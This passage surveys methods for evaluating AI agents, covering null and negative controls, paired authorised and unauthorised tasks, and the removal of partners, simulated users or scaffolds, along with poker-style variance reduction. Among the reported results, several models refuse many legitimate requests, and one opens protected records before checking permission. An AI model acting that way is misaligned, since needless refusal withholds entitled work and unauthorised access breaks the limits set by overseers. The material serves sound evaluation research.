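Some developers now run both extremes before testing any model. Fu and colleagues did this for their repair tasks, requiring that doing nothing leave the fault in place. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did it in *AGIBenchmark* for 24 invented tasks from travel, office work and software.

Each task had a reference solution that used only the tools available to agents. One check confirmed that this solution got full marks, and a second confirmed that an agent which declared itself finished at once would fail. Both are necessary because a grader that accepts everything would pass the first check, and one that rejects everything would pass the second.

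They then added negative controls, which are scripted runs with a deliberate defect. One script, for example, keeps using old information after a correction has arrived. Each task had four to ten controls, 147 in all, and each control had to fail on exactly the part of the score that its defect should affect. The null policy is the simplest negative control. The others test whether an agent can pass by doing most of the work but skipping the part that matters.

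Such controls catch only defects somebody thought of. After collecting 1,080 runs, the AGIBenchmark team had an AI coding assistant write a second scoring program from the task descriptions. In every run, the two programs agreed on whether the agent had reached its goal. But the team corrected three judgements about whether an agent had properly supported its report, because the original program had applied a looser standard than the task descriptions allowed.

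### Moving the zero

When a trivial answer will inevitably get some points, the evaluator can rescale the scores. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items to process on a budget far too small to run a language model on each one. The agents instead had to build something that fit the budget, such as a short program or a small trained model.

If an agent left items unanswered, the evaluators filled the gaps with answers that carried no information. On a task that asked whether a person or an AI had written each document, the filler was a confidence of 0.5. They then reported each agent's share of the possible gain, with the filler answers' score as the baseline. An agent that delivers nothing gets a gain of 0, and one that gets everything right gets 1. The document task used a measure called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI-written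 document gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing scores 0.5, so a score that looks like half marks is worth nothing:

| Agent's model | AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.822 | 64% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.774 | 55% |
| Opus 5 | 0.713 | 43% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.516 | 3% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.500 | 0% |

An agent gets a gain of zero whether it builds a useless detector or runs out of budget before delivering a detector, so neither failure adds to its average across tasks.

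Beating a trivial answer is a modest achievement. Sonthalia and colleagues also tried a fixed script that used the same budget as the agent to label a sample of items and train small models on the labels. In 31 of 60 runs, the agent did worse than the better of two such models. The script could do the job without making any decisions, so comparing the agent with it is a fairer test of what the agent's decisions added.

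Zhang and colleagues found an even narrower gap on ComtradeBench, where agents download and clean trade records. Agents built on Kimi and Claude each averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model averaged 96.8. The scaffold determined the important choices for every agent, so the models added at most 0.7 points to the script's score.

An evaluator can also set the top of the scale to a human result, as the Atari convention does with a human tester's score. In research there may be no known perfect result, but there may be a good human one. Suppose a training method that people invented raises a model's test score from 60 to 80, and an agent's method raises it from 60 to 64. The agent has achieved 4 of the 20 points, or 20% of the human gain, and an agent that changed nothing would score 0. If the agent already knew of the human method, some of the credit for its 4 points may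 belong to the people who invented that method, and the scale can't show how much.

A share of a human gain is easier to interpret than a raw score because it compares the agent with something a person has done. But the share depends heavily on which human result the evaluator chooses, and it could exceed 100% if the agent found a better method.

### When doing nothing is right

Benchmarks should keep some tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because agents need to know when to refuse. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that scoring agents by completed tasks already encourages them to go ahead without the information or permission they need. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. They also cite other researchers' observation that graders of web agents give a zero both to an agent that stops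 and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details.

They describe three situations in which an agent should pause. It may lack a detail that the next action requires, such as which of two employees called Sarah should get a bonus. It may be unable to confirm that an earlier step worked. Or it may be about to make a serious commitment that nobody has approved. In each case, a good agent says what is missing and asks for it, runs one limited check, or hands the decision to a person.

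A τ-bench agent that looks up the ticket, finds the rule and explains it to the customer deserves to pass, and an agent that stays silent doesn't, even though both leave the database in the same state. To tell them apart, a grader could require a record of the lookup and a correct reason. But agents can often reach the right conclusion in more than one way, so a strict list of required steps would fail some good refusals.

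### The same request with two right answers

Paired tasks avoid the need for such a list. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) contains 100 pairs of simulated company systems. In one pair, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient, who has passed verification in one version of the company's records and failed it in the other. In 98 of the pairs, the agent sees the same information at the start of both versions, so it can only find out which version it is in by consulting the records.

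An agent passes a pair only if it does no harm in the unauthorised version and completes the work without harm in the authorised one. A policy that refuses everything or never responds would pass half of the individual versions but none of the pairs. A policy that pays everything would also pass no pairs. An agent that tossed a coin each time would pass at most a quarter of the pairs. Before using the tasks, Zhao and Lin ran empty and refusing agents through the grader, which correctly recorded no harm and no completed work.

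| Agent | Harm when unauthorised | Work completed when authorised | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 7.7% | 66.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 34.3% | 91.7% | 59.3% |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 10.5% | 54.3% | 45.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 61.9% | 63.1% | 12.0% |

An agent that does nothing would rank first if scored only on harm, but it ranks last when scored on pairs of legitimate and unauthorised versions of a request. The two leading models, Astra and Neon, are effectively tied on pairs but fail for opposite reasons. Astra did little harm but explicitly refused 31.8% of the legitimate requests. Neon completed nearly all of the legitimate requests, but in about a third of the unauthorised versions it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. It then refused the request every time, so it would have passed 92.7% of the pairs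 if Zhao and Lin had ignored the early reads and graded only its final decisions.

These percentages describe this set of tasks and may not hold for company systems in general. Earlier runs of the models influenced which tasks stayed in the set, and Zhao and Lin added five replacement tasks after seeing results. The logic of the pairing doesn't depend on how they selected the tasks.

AGIBenchmark applies a similar idea to a different kind of inaction. In 12 of its tasks, the agent performs an operation, such as making a booking, and gets an ambiguous reply. The operation worked in one version and failed in the other, but the two versions look the same up to that point. An agent that assumes success will be right in the first version and wrong in the second. An agent that repeats the operation without checking will duplicate it in the first.

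Across 15 models, agents reached the goal in 67 of 180 runs when the operation had worked, and in 14 of 180 when it hadn't. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully retried. Many of the 67 successes therefore probably occurred only because the operation had already worked. A benchmark that included only runs where the operation had worked would have credited those agents with handling an ambiguous reply well.

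### Safe because it can't

An agent can also appear safe because it isn't able to do the dangerous thing. Suppose an agent obeys every request for a payment but operates the payment tool successfully only 40% of the time. A safety test that requests unauthorised payments and counts harmless runs would give it a score of 60%, even though it never refuses. If the company improves the tool so that the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the score falls to 10%, although the agent is no more willing to make unauthorised payments than before.

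The authorised half of a pair helps to expose this. An agent that can't make a legitimate payment gives no evidence of restraint by failing to make a forbidden one. Pairing doesn't remove the problem completely, because an unreliable agent may happen to succeed in the authorised version and fail in the other. If it succeeds with probability $p$ each time, it passes a pair with probability

$$p(1-p),$$

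which is 24% for the agent with the faulty tool and never more than 25%. Running each version twice and requiring the right result every time would cut that maximum to about 6%.

Evaluators can also record breakdowns separately from refusals, as Zhao and Lin do for blocked connections, cut-off replies and failed attempts to change a record. These accounted for at most 1.2% of results for any model, so breakdowns explain little of the more cautious models' low harm rates. After a network outage caused their system to record 109 failed translations, Grynets and colleagues similarly began marking such cases as inconclusive, because the agent never had a chance to succeed or fail.

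Even a deliberate refusal may not be based on the facts that justify it. GPT 6.2 Sol consulted the records that distinguish the two versions in only 68.8% of its unauthorised runs, and in 9.7% it did harm before seeing enough evidence. So in at least a fifth of its unauthorised runs, it stayed safe without having looked at those records, although something else it read may sometimes have given it a good reason to stop. Sol also refused 45.2% of legitimate requests, which suggests that some of this safety came from a general reluctance to act.

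A further experiment tested whether agents that opened protected records too early were unable to follow the rules or had failed to think of them in time. Zhao and Lin wrote 12 new pairs in which reading a record could itself be a violation, and finalised them before running any models. They gave four models a short checklist of what to confirm, without telling them what they would find. The models passed between 30.6% and 86.1% of the pairs without the checklist, and between 97.2% and 100% with it. With the checklist, the models could do the authorised work and hold back when they should, so their earlier failures came mainly from not anticipating which checks to make.

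## Experiments that remove the partner, the user or the scaffold

An agent usually acts with help from a partner, a user or a scaffold. To find out what each one adds, evaluators keep the task the same, remove or replace one contributor, and measure how much the score changes. When they remove a contributor, the change is a difference reward measured in real runs.

The measured effect of removing a contributor depends on who takes over its job. Suppose an agent and its customers together fix 60 of 100 faulty phones. Without the agent, the customers fix 20, so the agent's effect is 40 phones. Without the customers, nobody can press the buttons and every phone stays broken, so the customers' effect is 60. But if the agent gets remote control of the phones, it might fix 80 without the customers, and their effect would then be 60 minus 80, or −20.

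### A partner who may not be needed

In the video game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and a score. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Researchers use the game to test agents with partners they have never met, and usually judge the agents by the team's score. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) checked whether a high score means that the agent cooperated.

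Each action has preconditions, which must hold before a player can take it, and effects. Two actions are interdependent when one player's action supplies a precondition of the other's, as when one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. These two actions count as constructive if the onion ends up where the goal requires and the players aren't just passing it back and forth.

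The study tested four agents, called COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, whose developers had trained them with a varied set of simulated partners. Each agent played with a scripted partner, a copy of itself, a model of human play, and people. The researchers recruited 36 students, five of whom took part only in a pilot. In one kitchen the players had to pass things to each other to make any soup, and in the other either player could do the whole job. These are the averages with human partners:

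| Agent | Score, passing optional | Constructive pairs, passing optional | Score, passing required | Constructive pairs, passing required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

The correlation between score and constructive pairs was 0.81 where passing was required and only 0.19 where it was optional. The higher correlation is partly a result of the kitchen's design, because a team that can't make soup without passing ingredients has to pass more of them to serve more soup. The agents' responses to their partners are more revealing. When people put something down for the agent to use, the agent failed to take it up 70% to 98% of the time in the kitchen where passing was optional, compared with about 40% where it was required.

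Biswas and colleagues conclude that the team's score is poor evidence of cooperation when one player can do the job alone, since people may make up for a partner that isn't helping. But their metric doesn't measure contribution either, because an agent that cooks soups alone adds to the score without forming any interdependent pairs. In the optional kitchen, COLE's teams scored more than three times as much as FCP's with only one more constructive pair per game, so passing is unlikely to explain the difference. When the researchers retrained three of the agents with a bonus for constructive pairs, the number of pairs rose but the task score stayed about the same.

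A run in which the person cooks alone would measure the agent's effect on the score. But the person would probably change their plan. Someone who knows that no help is coming starts fetching onions at once, while someone with an unresponsive partner may waste time offering them. The difference between the runs with and without the agent would therefore include this change as well as any soup the agent made. That difference is useful for deciding whether to use the agent, and trials that deny AI to some workers measure the same thing. It doesn't show how much of the cooking the agent did. In the kitchen where passing is required, the score is zero if either player is missing, so this method credits each of them with all of the soup.

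### A customer who controls the phone

In the original τ-bench, the simulated customer could only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a set of telephone-support tasks in which the customer also acts. The agent can look up the account or enable roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode or restart the phone. A task succeeds if the phone works at the end.

The experiment used the same tasks in three modes. In the default mode, the agent has to guide the customer. In the no-user mode, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and operates the phone directly. In the third mode, the agent works with the customer again but gets a list of every correct action, including the customer's, so it only has to get the plan carried out.

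GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the default mode and about 18 points more in the no-user mode. The gap was 25 points for o4-mini. These are 2025 models, and current agents do much better on such tasks. The gap between the two modes was 30 to 40 points on tasks that needed few actions and under 20 on those that needed many, because the longer tasks were hard for the agents even when they had full control.

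The gap measures how much an agent's performance drops when it has to work through another person. It doesn't measure the customer's share of the work, because in the no-user mode the agent takes over the customer's tools. The agent also receives the facts of the case in writing in that mode, so the gap includes the difficulty of getting those facts out of a conversation. Measuring the agent's own effect would require a different run, with the customer and the phone but no agent. Real customers sometimes restart their phones without being asked, but the benchmark limits the simulated customer to acting on the agent's requests. The phone would therefore stay broken in that run, and the agent would get credit for every repair.

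### Replacing the simulated customer

A simulated customer can also make the agent's job easier or harder than a real one would. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept τ-bench's agent and grader but replaced the simulated customer with 451 people across 165 tasks. They compared the results with those from 31 language models playing the customer. The models were more cooperative than the people, gave more of their details at the start and pushed back less when the agent made mistakes. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rate above its rate with people. *ARGUS* (2026), which presents a framework for simulating users, reports a related shortcut in which the simulated user makes the task easier by giving away information too early.

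Simulated customers also cause failures. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations and found that the customer's mistakes made success impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of those about phones. They attribute the lower rate for phones to the customer's tools and the state of the phone, which limit what the customer can do.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites an experiment on the retail tasks in which changing only the model that played the customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The choice of customer model can therefore change a score by as much as an improvement to the agent would.

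### The same model in another scaffold

An evaluator can't remove the scaffold entirely, because a language model without one has no way to act. The usual experiment replaces it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, moved seven benchmarks from their original software to one shared scaffold while keeping the tasks and the rules for success. They tested 15 models in more than 400,000 runs and compared the results with the published scores:

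| Model and test | Original scaffold | Shared scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, database tasks | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, τ-bench retail | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, τ-bench retail | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, τ²-bench retail | 81.1% | 45.6% |

On the retail tasks, GPT-4o led by 41 points with the original scaffold and trailed by 27 with the shared one. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of GPT-3.5's gain on database tasks to formatting. The original scaffold often failed to extract commands from the model's text, whereas the shared one let the model fill in structured fields.

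Part of DeepSeek's 35.5-point drop came from how badly the shared scaffold suited it, so the full drop doesn't measure the original scaffold's contribution. The shared scaffold limited agents to 20 steps, and running out of steps accounted for about a quarter of DeepSeek's failures across the benchmarks. Unreadable output accounted for more than a third. The prompts, tool format and error handling also changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

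Changing the environment had a similar effect. Some tasks require searching the web, where pages disappear or block automated visitors. When saved copies of the reference pages replaced the live web, the success rate of Qwen3-30B, a small model, rose from 24.5% to 59.0%. On a different benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's rose from 30.6% to 68.3%. Zhu and colleagues warn against attributing these gains to the web's unreliability, because the saved collection also contained less irrelevant material.

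### Two parts that add up to too much

Changing one part of a scaffold at a time avoids some of this confusion. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built imitation email, calendar, document, file-storage and chat services, and wrote 44 office tasks for them. They then switched two parts of the scaffold on and off separately: a set of "skills", which are files that explain the commands for each service, and a general prompt with five rules about safety and five about doing the work properly.

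In OpenClaw, an agent framework that works with many models, all six models succeeded on 0–8% of the ordinary tasks with both parts off and 39–63% with both on. For some models, the researchers ran all four combinations, which makes it possible to calculate the interaction between the parts:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{skills}) - v(\text{prompt}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

Here $v$ is the success rate with the named parts switched on. If each part adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, $I$ is zero. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was −60 points. Sonnet scored 0% with neither part and 56% with both, so its scores with one part at a time must add up to about 56 + 0 + 60 = 116, an average of 58%. An evaluator who starts with neither part and tests adding each one alone would credit each with about 58 points on average, for a total of about twice the real gain of 56 points. An evaluator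 who starts with both and tests removing each one alone would find that the score hardly changes on average, and would credit the two parts with roughly nothing in total. A Shapley value would split the 56 points between the parts.

Li and colleagues suggest that the interaction reflects a ceiling. Either part is enough to make the easier tasks possible, and neither helps with the hardest ones. The two effects were roughly additive for the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was further from that ceiling.

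The skills and the prompt also interacted on safety tasks. In a framework called Gemini CLI, Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 48% of those runs with only the skills and in 33% with both. In OpenClaw, models with neither took almost no unsafe actions because they could hardly do anything. An evaluator who tested the prompt without the skills could easily conclude that the prompt's safety rules had no effect.

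With both parts off, between 39% and 65% of runs ended within three steps, often because the model didn't know which commands existed. The low scores therefore don't show that the models lacked ability. Li and colleagues call this an "information floor", and its level depends on the framework. Without the two parts, GPT-5.4 scored 1% in OpenClaw but 30% in Codex, OpenAI's own framework, which has built-in tool definitions. With both parts on, it scored 53% in OpenClaw and within six points of that in Codex, so the same additions raised its score by 52 points in OpenClaw and by at most 29 in Codex. These gains may not carry over to new tasks, because the researchers had refined the scaffold on the tasks they used to test it.

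Li and colleagues also say that the scaffold matters more than the choice of model, because the top five models finished within 10 points of each other. This is true of the choices they compared, but it doesn't mean that the model contributes little, since even the best scaffold would score zero without one.

### One coder for every researcher

Replacing one contributor with the same substitute in every run lets evaluators compare the others. An AI agent that does research has to choose experiments and write the code to run them, and a poor result could come from either. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides this work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Two other models check the messages in each direction to keep each agent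 to its own job.

The baseline comes from 24 human experts who used the same Coder to work on eight problems in AI research. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one processor. For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt and calculated how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average run against the best human attempt.

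Both sides used the same Coder, so its skill alone can't explain the model's lead. It could still favour one side, because experts who are used to inspecting their own code may be hindered more than a model when they can only read reports. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore treat the multiplier as relative to this Coder.

Another experiment tested whether dividing the work held the Researcher back. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as Researcher with a separate Coder and 0.80 when it did both jobs itself. The ratio is 1.05, but its interval runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. The experiment covered only Opus 4.8, with a Coder built on the same model.

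Another experiment removed the feedback on how the Researcher's attempts scored. On the four problems tested, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. The human experts had seen their scores, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with experts who also worked without them.

### Running the experiments an agent would have skipped

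*TasteVal* gives the model a problem to solve. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) instead gave six models recent papers on language processing and let them decide what to investigate. Each agent proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them. Two fixed models then ran the experiments, including those ranked last, and a panel of three models judged the results. The rejected experiments, whose results would remain unknown in ordinary research, served as the counterfactual for the agent's choice.

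The panel and a separate novelty check rated 194 of the 415 proposals as sound, valuable and new. The agents' top choices matched the panel's favourite more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the first experiment each agent had listed. A company may therefore gain little by letting the agent choose from its own list instead of running the first item. This is compatible with Opus 5.5's strong result in *TasteVal*, since an agent can be good at designing an experiment and learning from the outcome without being good at ranking its ideas in advance.

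### Solo runs in language-model teams

Kanke also compared single agents with teams of agents using the same model. In each team, two agents drafted experiments, a third criticised them and a fourth made the selection. Teams averaged 2.67 good proposals out of five, compared with 2.00 for single agents, but the difference was too uncertain to count as an improvement. Each set of proposals cost about 24 dollars with a team and about 15 dollars with a single agent.

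Yang and Shi made a similar comparison between a single agent and a team of three, using the airline, retail and telephone customer service tasks from τ²-bench. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, one operated the database and one advised on company policy. When the researchers limited how much text the team could generate, based on the single agent's use, the team scored an average of 28 points below the single agent, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44 points below. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent's score while generating 5.5 times as much text.

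These results are evidence against this particular team more than against teamwork in general. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written. Testing a faulty team understates what the extra agents could add, much as using a weakened control exaggerates a contributor's effect. Yang and Shi had built a corrected version of the team but didn't run it on the full set of tasks.

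A solo run can also serve as a training signal. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train pairs of language models on mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. If both simply receive the team's reward, the Thinker learns to repeat whatever it wrote before a correct answer, even if the Solver ignored it. Li and colleagues therefore have the Solver also answer the problem alone, and give the Thinker a credit of

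$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}.$$

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the Thinker gets 1 when the Solver succeeds only with its help, 0 when the Solver would have succeeded anyway, and −1 when the Thinker's reasoning makes the Solver miss a question it would have got right. As with other difference rewards, subtracting the Solver's unaided score doesn't bias the training.

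The same calculation doesn't work for the Solver, because removing it leaves no answer. The Solver would get full credit for every success, however much of the reasoning came from the Thinker. Li and colleagues instead base the Solver's reward on a mixture of the team's result and the Solver's result when it works alone.

On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, this method beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models in the main comparison. Results on other tests were mixed. On one set of competition problems, the smallest model scored 15 points higher than with a shared reward, and another model scored 12.5 points lower. The method also needs extra computation for the solo runs, and the researchers didn't give the shared-reward teams an equal amount. As the Solver gets better at working alone, the Thinker will also receive less and less credit for reasoning of the same quality.

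## Dividing up the result of a recorded run

An evaluator has to run the task again to remove a partner or a scaffold. But often the evaluator has only the record of one run, and wants to know how much of its result came from the agent's decisions and how much from chance. Reinforcement-learning researchers approach this by tracking how the expected final score changes from moment to moment.

### Skill and luck in a single win

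*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) begins with two people who each choose lottery numbers, one of whom wins a million dollars. The winner's choice led to the prize, but both choices had the same expected value, so the difference in their results is luck. To extend this to longer tasks, Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature, whose fixed policy matches the environment's probabilities.

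Let $V(s)$ be the expected final score from state $s$ if the agent keeps following its policy, and $Q(s,a)$ the expected score once it has taken action $a$. The agent's advantage is $A = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, or how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. Nature's advantage $B$ is the value of the state that actually followed, minus the average value of the states that could have followed. If only the final score counts, the result $G$ of a run is

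$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t A_t + \sum_t B_t.$$

The equation holds for every run because each term is a change in the expected score, and the changes add up to the gap between the starting value and the result. (The general version also gives later rewards less weight.)

Suppose an agent wins a game in which it and nature move alternately, and a win is worth 1:

| Move | Expected score before | Expected score after | Change |
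|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nature | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Agent | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Nature | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.3 |

The agent's skill comes to −0.1 and its luck to +0.6. Adding these to the starting value of 0.5 gives the final score of 1. The agent won, but its choices in this game were slightly worse than its usual ones.

This requires the expected scores, which an analyst usually has to estimate. Pan and Schölkopf trained neural networks to learn all three parts from recorded play, and used them to train agents on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. In games without randomness, including the luck term made no difference, as the theory predicts. In games with randomness, agents that accounted for both skill and luck scored highest, followed by those that accounted for skill alone. These results are evidence that the split helps agents learn, but they don't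 show whether the credit in any particular game was right.

### Where the agent's competence goes

A skill of −0.1 doesn't make the agent a bad player. When an agent's actions are measured against its own policy, their advantages average zero in every state, because

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) = 0.$$

An expert that always makes the same excellent move has a skill of zero in every game, while an erratic beginner gets positive skill whenever it chooses better than it usually does. The starting value includes all of the expert's advantage, along with everything the environment would have supplied anyway. For the agent that clears 75 of 100 faults, the starting value is 0.75, of which 0.60 would be there with no agent.

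The way out is to measure the actions against a different policy. If $\mu$ is the agent's policy and $\pi$ a reference policy, then

$$V^{\mu}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_t A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The left side is the agent's net effect over the reference policy. The right side scores each action in the agent's own runs by how much it changes the expected result if the reference policy takes over from there. This is the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002. Pan and Schölkopf derive it by averaging their own equation over the agent's runs, where nature's advantages drop out because they average to zero whatever the agent does. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves it by changing one policy into the other a step at a time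 and adding up the differences. The sum of hourly effects on the server in the discussion of stepwise inaction is the same lemma with an idle policy as the reference.

Suppose the fault-clearing agent always reads the log and then applies a repair, and that all faults are alike. For a fault that clears, the two ways of measuring give:

| Part of the result | Against the agent's own policy | Against doing nothing |
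|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Reading the log | 0 | 0 |
| Applying the repair | 0 | +0.15 |
| Luck | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Result | 1 | 1 |

For a fault that stays open, the luck is −0.75. Luck averages zero over many faults, and the right-hand column shows 0.15 as the net effect of the repair.

Reading the log gets no credit, even if the agent couldn't have chosen the repair without it, because an idle policy would never use what the log revealed. The credit is divided differently if the reference policy never opens a log but applies the right repair when the log is already open. This policy also clears 60% of faults, so the net effect is still 0.15, but reading the log now gets all the credit and the repair gets none. The lemma guarantees the total, but the division among steps depends on the choice of reference policy.

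### Poker without the luck of the cards

The same arithmetic can greatly reduce the amount of data an evaluation needs. In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets), which professionals consider a huge margin. The cards add so much noise that this result was only borderline statistically significant.

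Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, reduce the noise with control variates. A control variate is a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the result and whose average the evaluator already knows. Subtracting its deviation from that average leaves the expected result unchanged and removes some of the variation. In poker, the evaluator writes down an estimate $u$ of how much each possible card is worth to the player. After the dealer turns over card $o$, the correction to the player's winnings is

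$$E[u(\text{card})] - u(o).$$

Say a good card is worth an estimated 4 chips and turns up a quarter of the time, while any other card is worth an estimated −2. The average value of the draw is then −0.5 chips. The evaluator subtracts 4.5 chips from the player's winnings when the good card comes and adds 1.5 when it doesn't. These corrections average zero, since −4.5 × ¼ + 1.5 × ¾ = 0. They would average zero with any other estimates, because the evaluator knows the deck's probabilities exactly. Poor estimates leave more noise in the result but don't bias it.

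Earlier methods corrected for the cards in this way, and AIVAT also corrects for the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Good poker players have to randomise, so whether a player bluffs on a given hand depends partly on chance. AIVAT then averages over the other private cards the player could have held, weighted by how likely the player was to bet the same way with them. In Pan and Schölkopf's terms, it removes estimates of the luck and skill of a particular hand and keeps an estimate of the starting value, which reflects general competence. With perfect estimates and full knowledge of both strategies, AIVAT would produce the same estimate from every hand.

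Burch and colleagues came close to this in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. When a strategy played against itself, knowing one player's strategy cut the standard deviation from 3.5 chips per game to 0.006. That was a best case, because the card values came from the same strategy. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, the reduction was between 48% and 75%. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with a million hands and rough card values, the standard deviation fell from 25.96 chips to 8.10. Correcting for the cards alone lowered it only to 21.29. The number of hands an evaluator needs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the drop to 8.10 cuts that number to about a tenth.

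The guarantee against bias holds only if the value estimates are not tuned on the hands being evaluated, a condition that earlier work had left unstated. In May 2026, Kim and Sandholm, in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, took 10,000 published hands played by the program Pluribus and human professionals, and tuned the value estimates on those same hands to make the variance as small as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, when poker players regard 0.1 as immense. They can't all have won, because one player's winnings are the others' losses. By tuning the estimates towards a chosen result, Kim and Sandholm could make every player appear to have won, or every player appear to have lost, with $p$-values below $10^{-60}$.

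The corrections fail here because they no longer average zero once the estimates depend on which cards came up. The remedy is to choose the estimates before seeing the hands. Kim and Sandholm know of no published evaluation that broke this rule, and they accept the original finding about Pluribus, though that finding depends heavily on the correction. Measured by chips alone, Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. The AIVAT estimate was a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25.

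Kim and Sandholm also gave less weight to hands where the value estimates were uncertain. This cut the number of hands needed by 43.0% compared with the unweighted version of the same estimator, and by about 27% compared with simply counting chips. The second reduction is smaller because the unweighted version was noisier than counting chips.

### Rerunning with one action changed

An evaluator who can restore a run to an earlier moment can test an action more directly by replacing it, letting the run continue, and seeing whether the result changes. But an agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt even with the original action, so a success after the replacement may not be an effect of the new action.

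*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) deals with this by adding a placebo. Its tasks come from a simulated online shop, where an agent issues refunds, handles product recalls and records damaged stock. After a failed run, another model reads the record and proposes a replacement for one action. The software restores the shop to the moment before that action, carries out the replacement, and has the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, which serves as the placebo. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original. The software deletes any free text from the replacement so that the diagnosing model can't use it to pass the agent a plan.

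On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Subtracting the placebo's success rate made little difference to the scores because Canale and Soulis kept only failures that rarely recovered on a restart, and those succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. If the failures recovered more often on a restart, leaving out the placebo would inflate the scores much more.

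Most earlier benchmarks instead compare a model's diagnosis with a label from a person or another model marking the "decisive" step. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step matches such labels 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. That shortcut doesn't work when the diagnosis has to repair the run. Forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. But a successful repair doesn't prove what originally caused the failure, because a good action late in a run can make up for a much earlier mistake.

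Repeating both versions several times averages out the luck. An evaluator can also remove much of it by using the same random numbers in both. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, do this for a language model that configures a mobile-phone base station and reports to its operator. They ask how the report would have differed if the operator had worded the request differently. A language model can choose each word by adding a random number to each candidate's log-probability and taking the candidate with the highest total. If the software saves those random numbers and reuses them with the new request, any change in the model's words comes from the request. The random influences on the mobile network are hidden, so a neural network infers them from the original run.

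The "real" network in this experiment was also a simulation, so Farzaneh and colleagues could check their results against the true answer. Over 100 test cases, their method's average error in predicting data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the real system with the new request. A language model judge picked the method's report as the closest to the truth in 92% of cases. The fresh run does worse because it shows what the new request could lead to on another occasion, with different traffic and interference.

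### Why the single case stays undetermined

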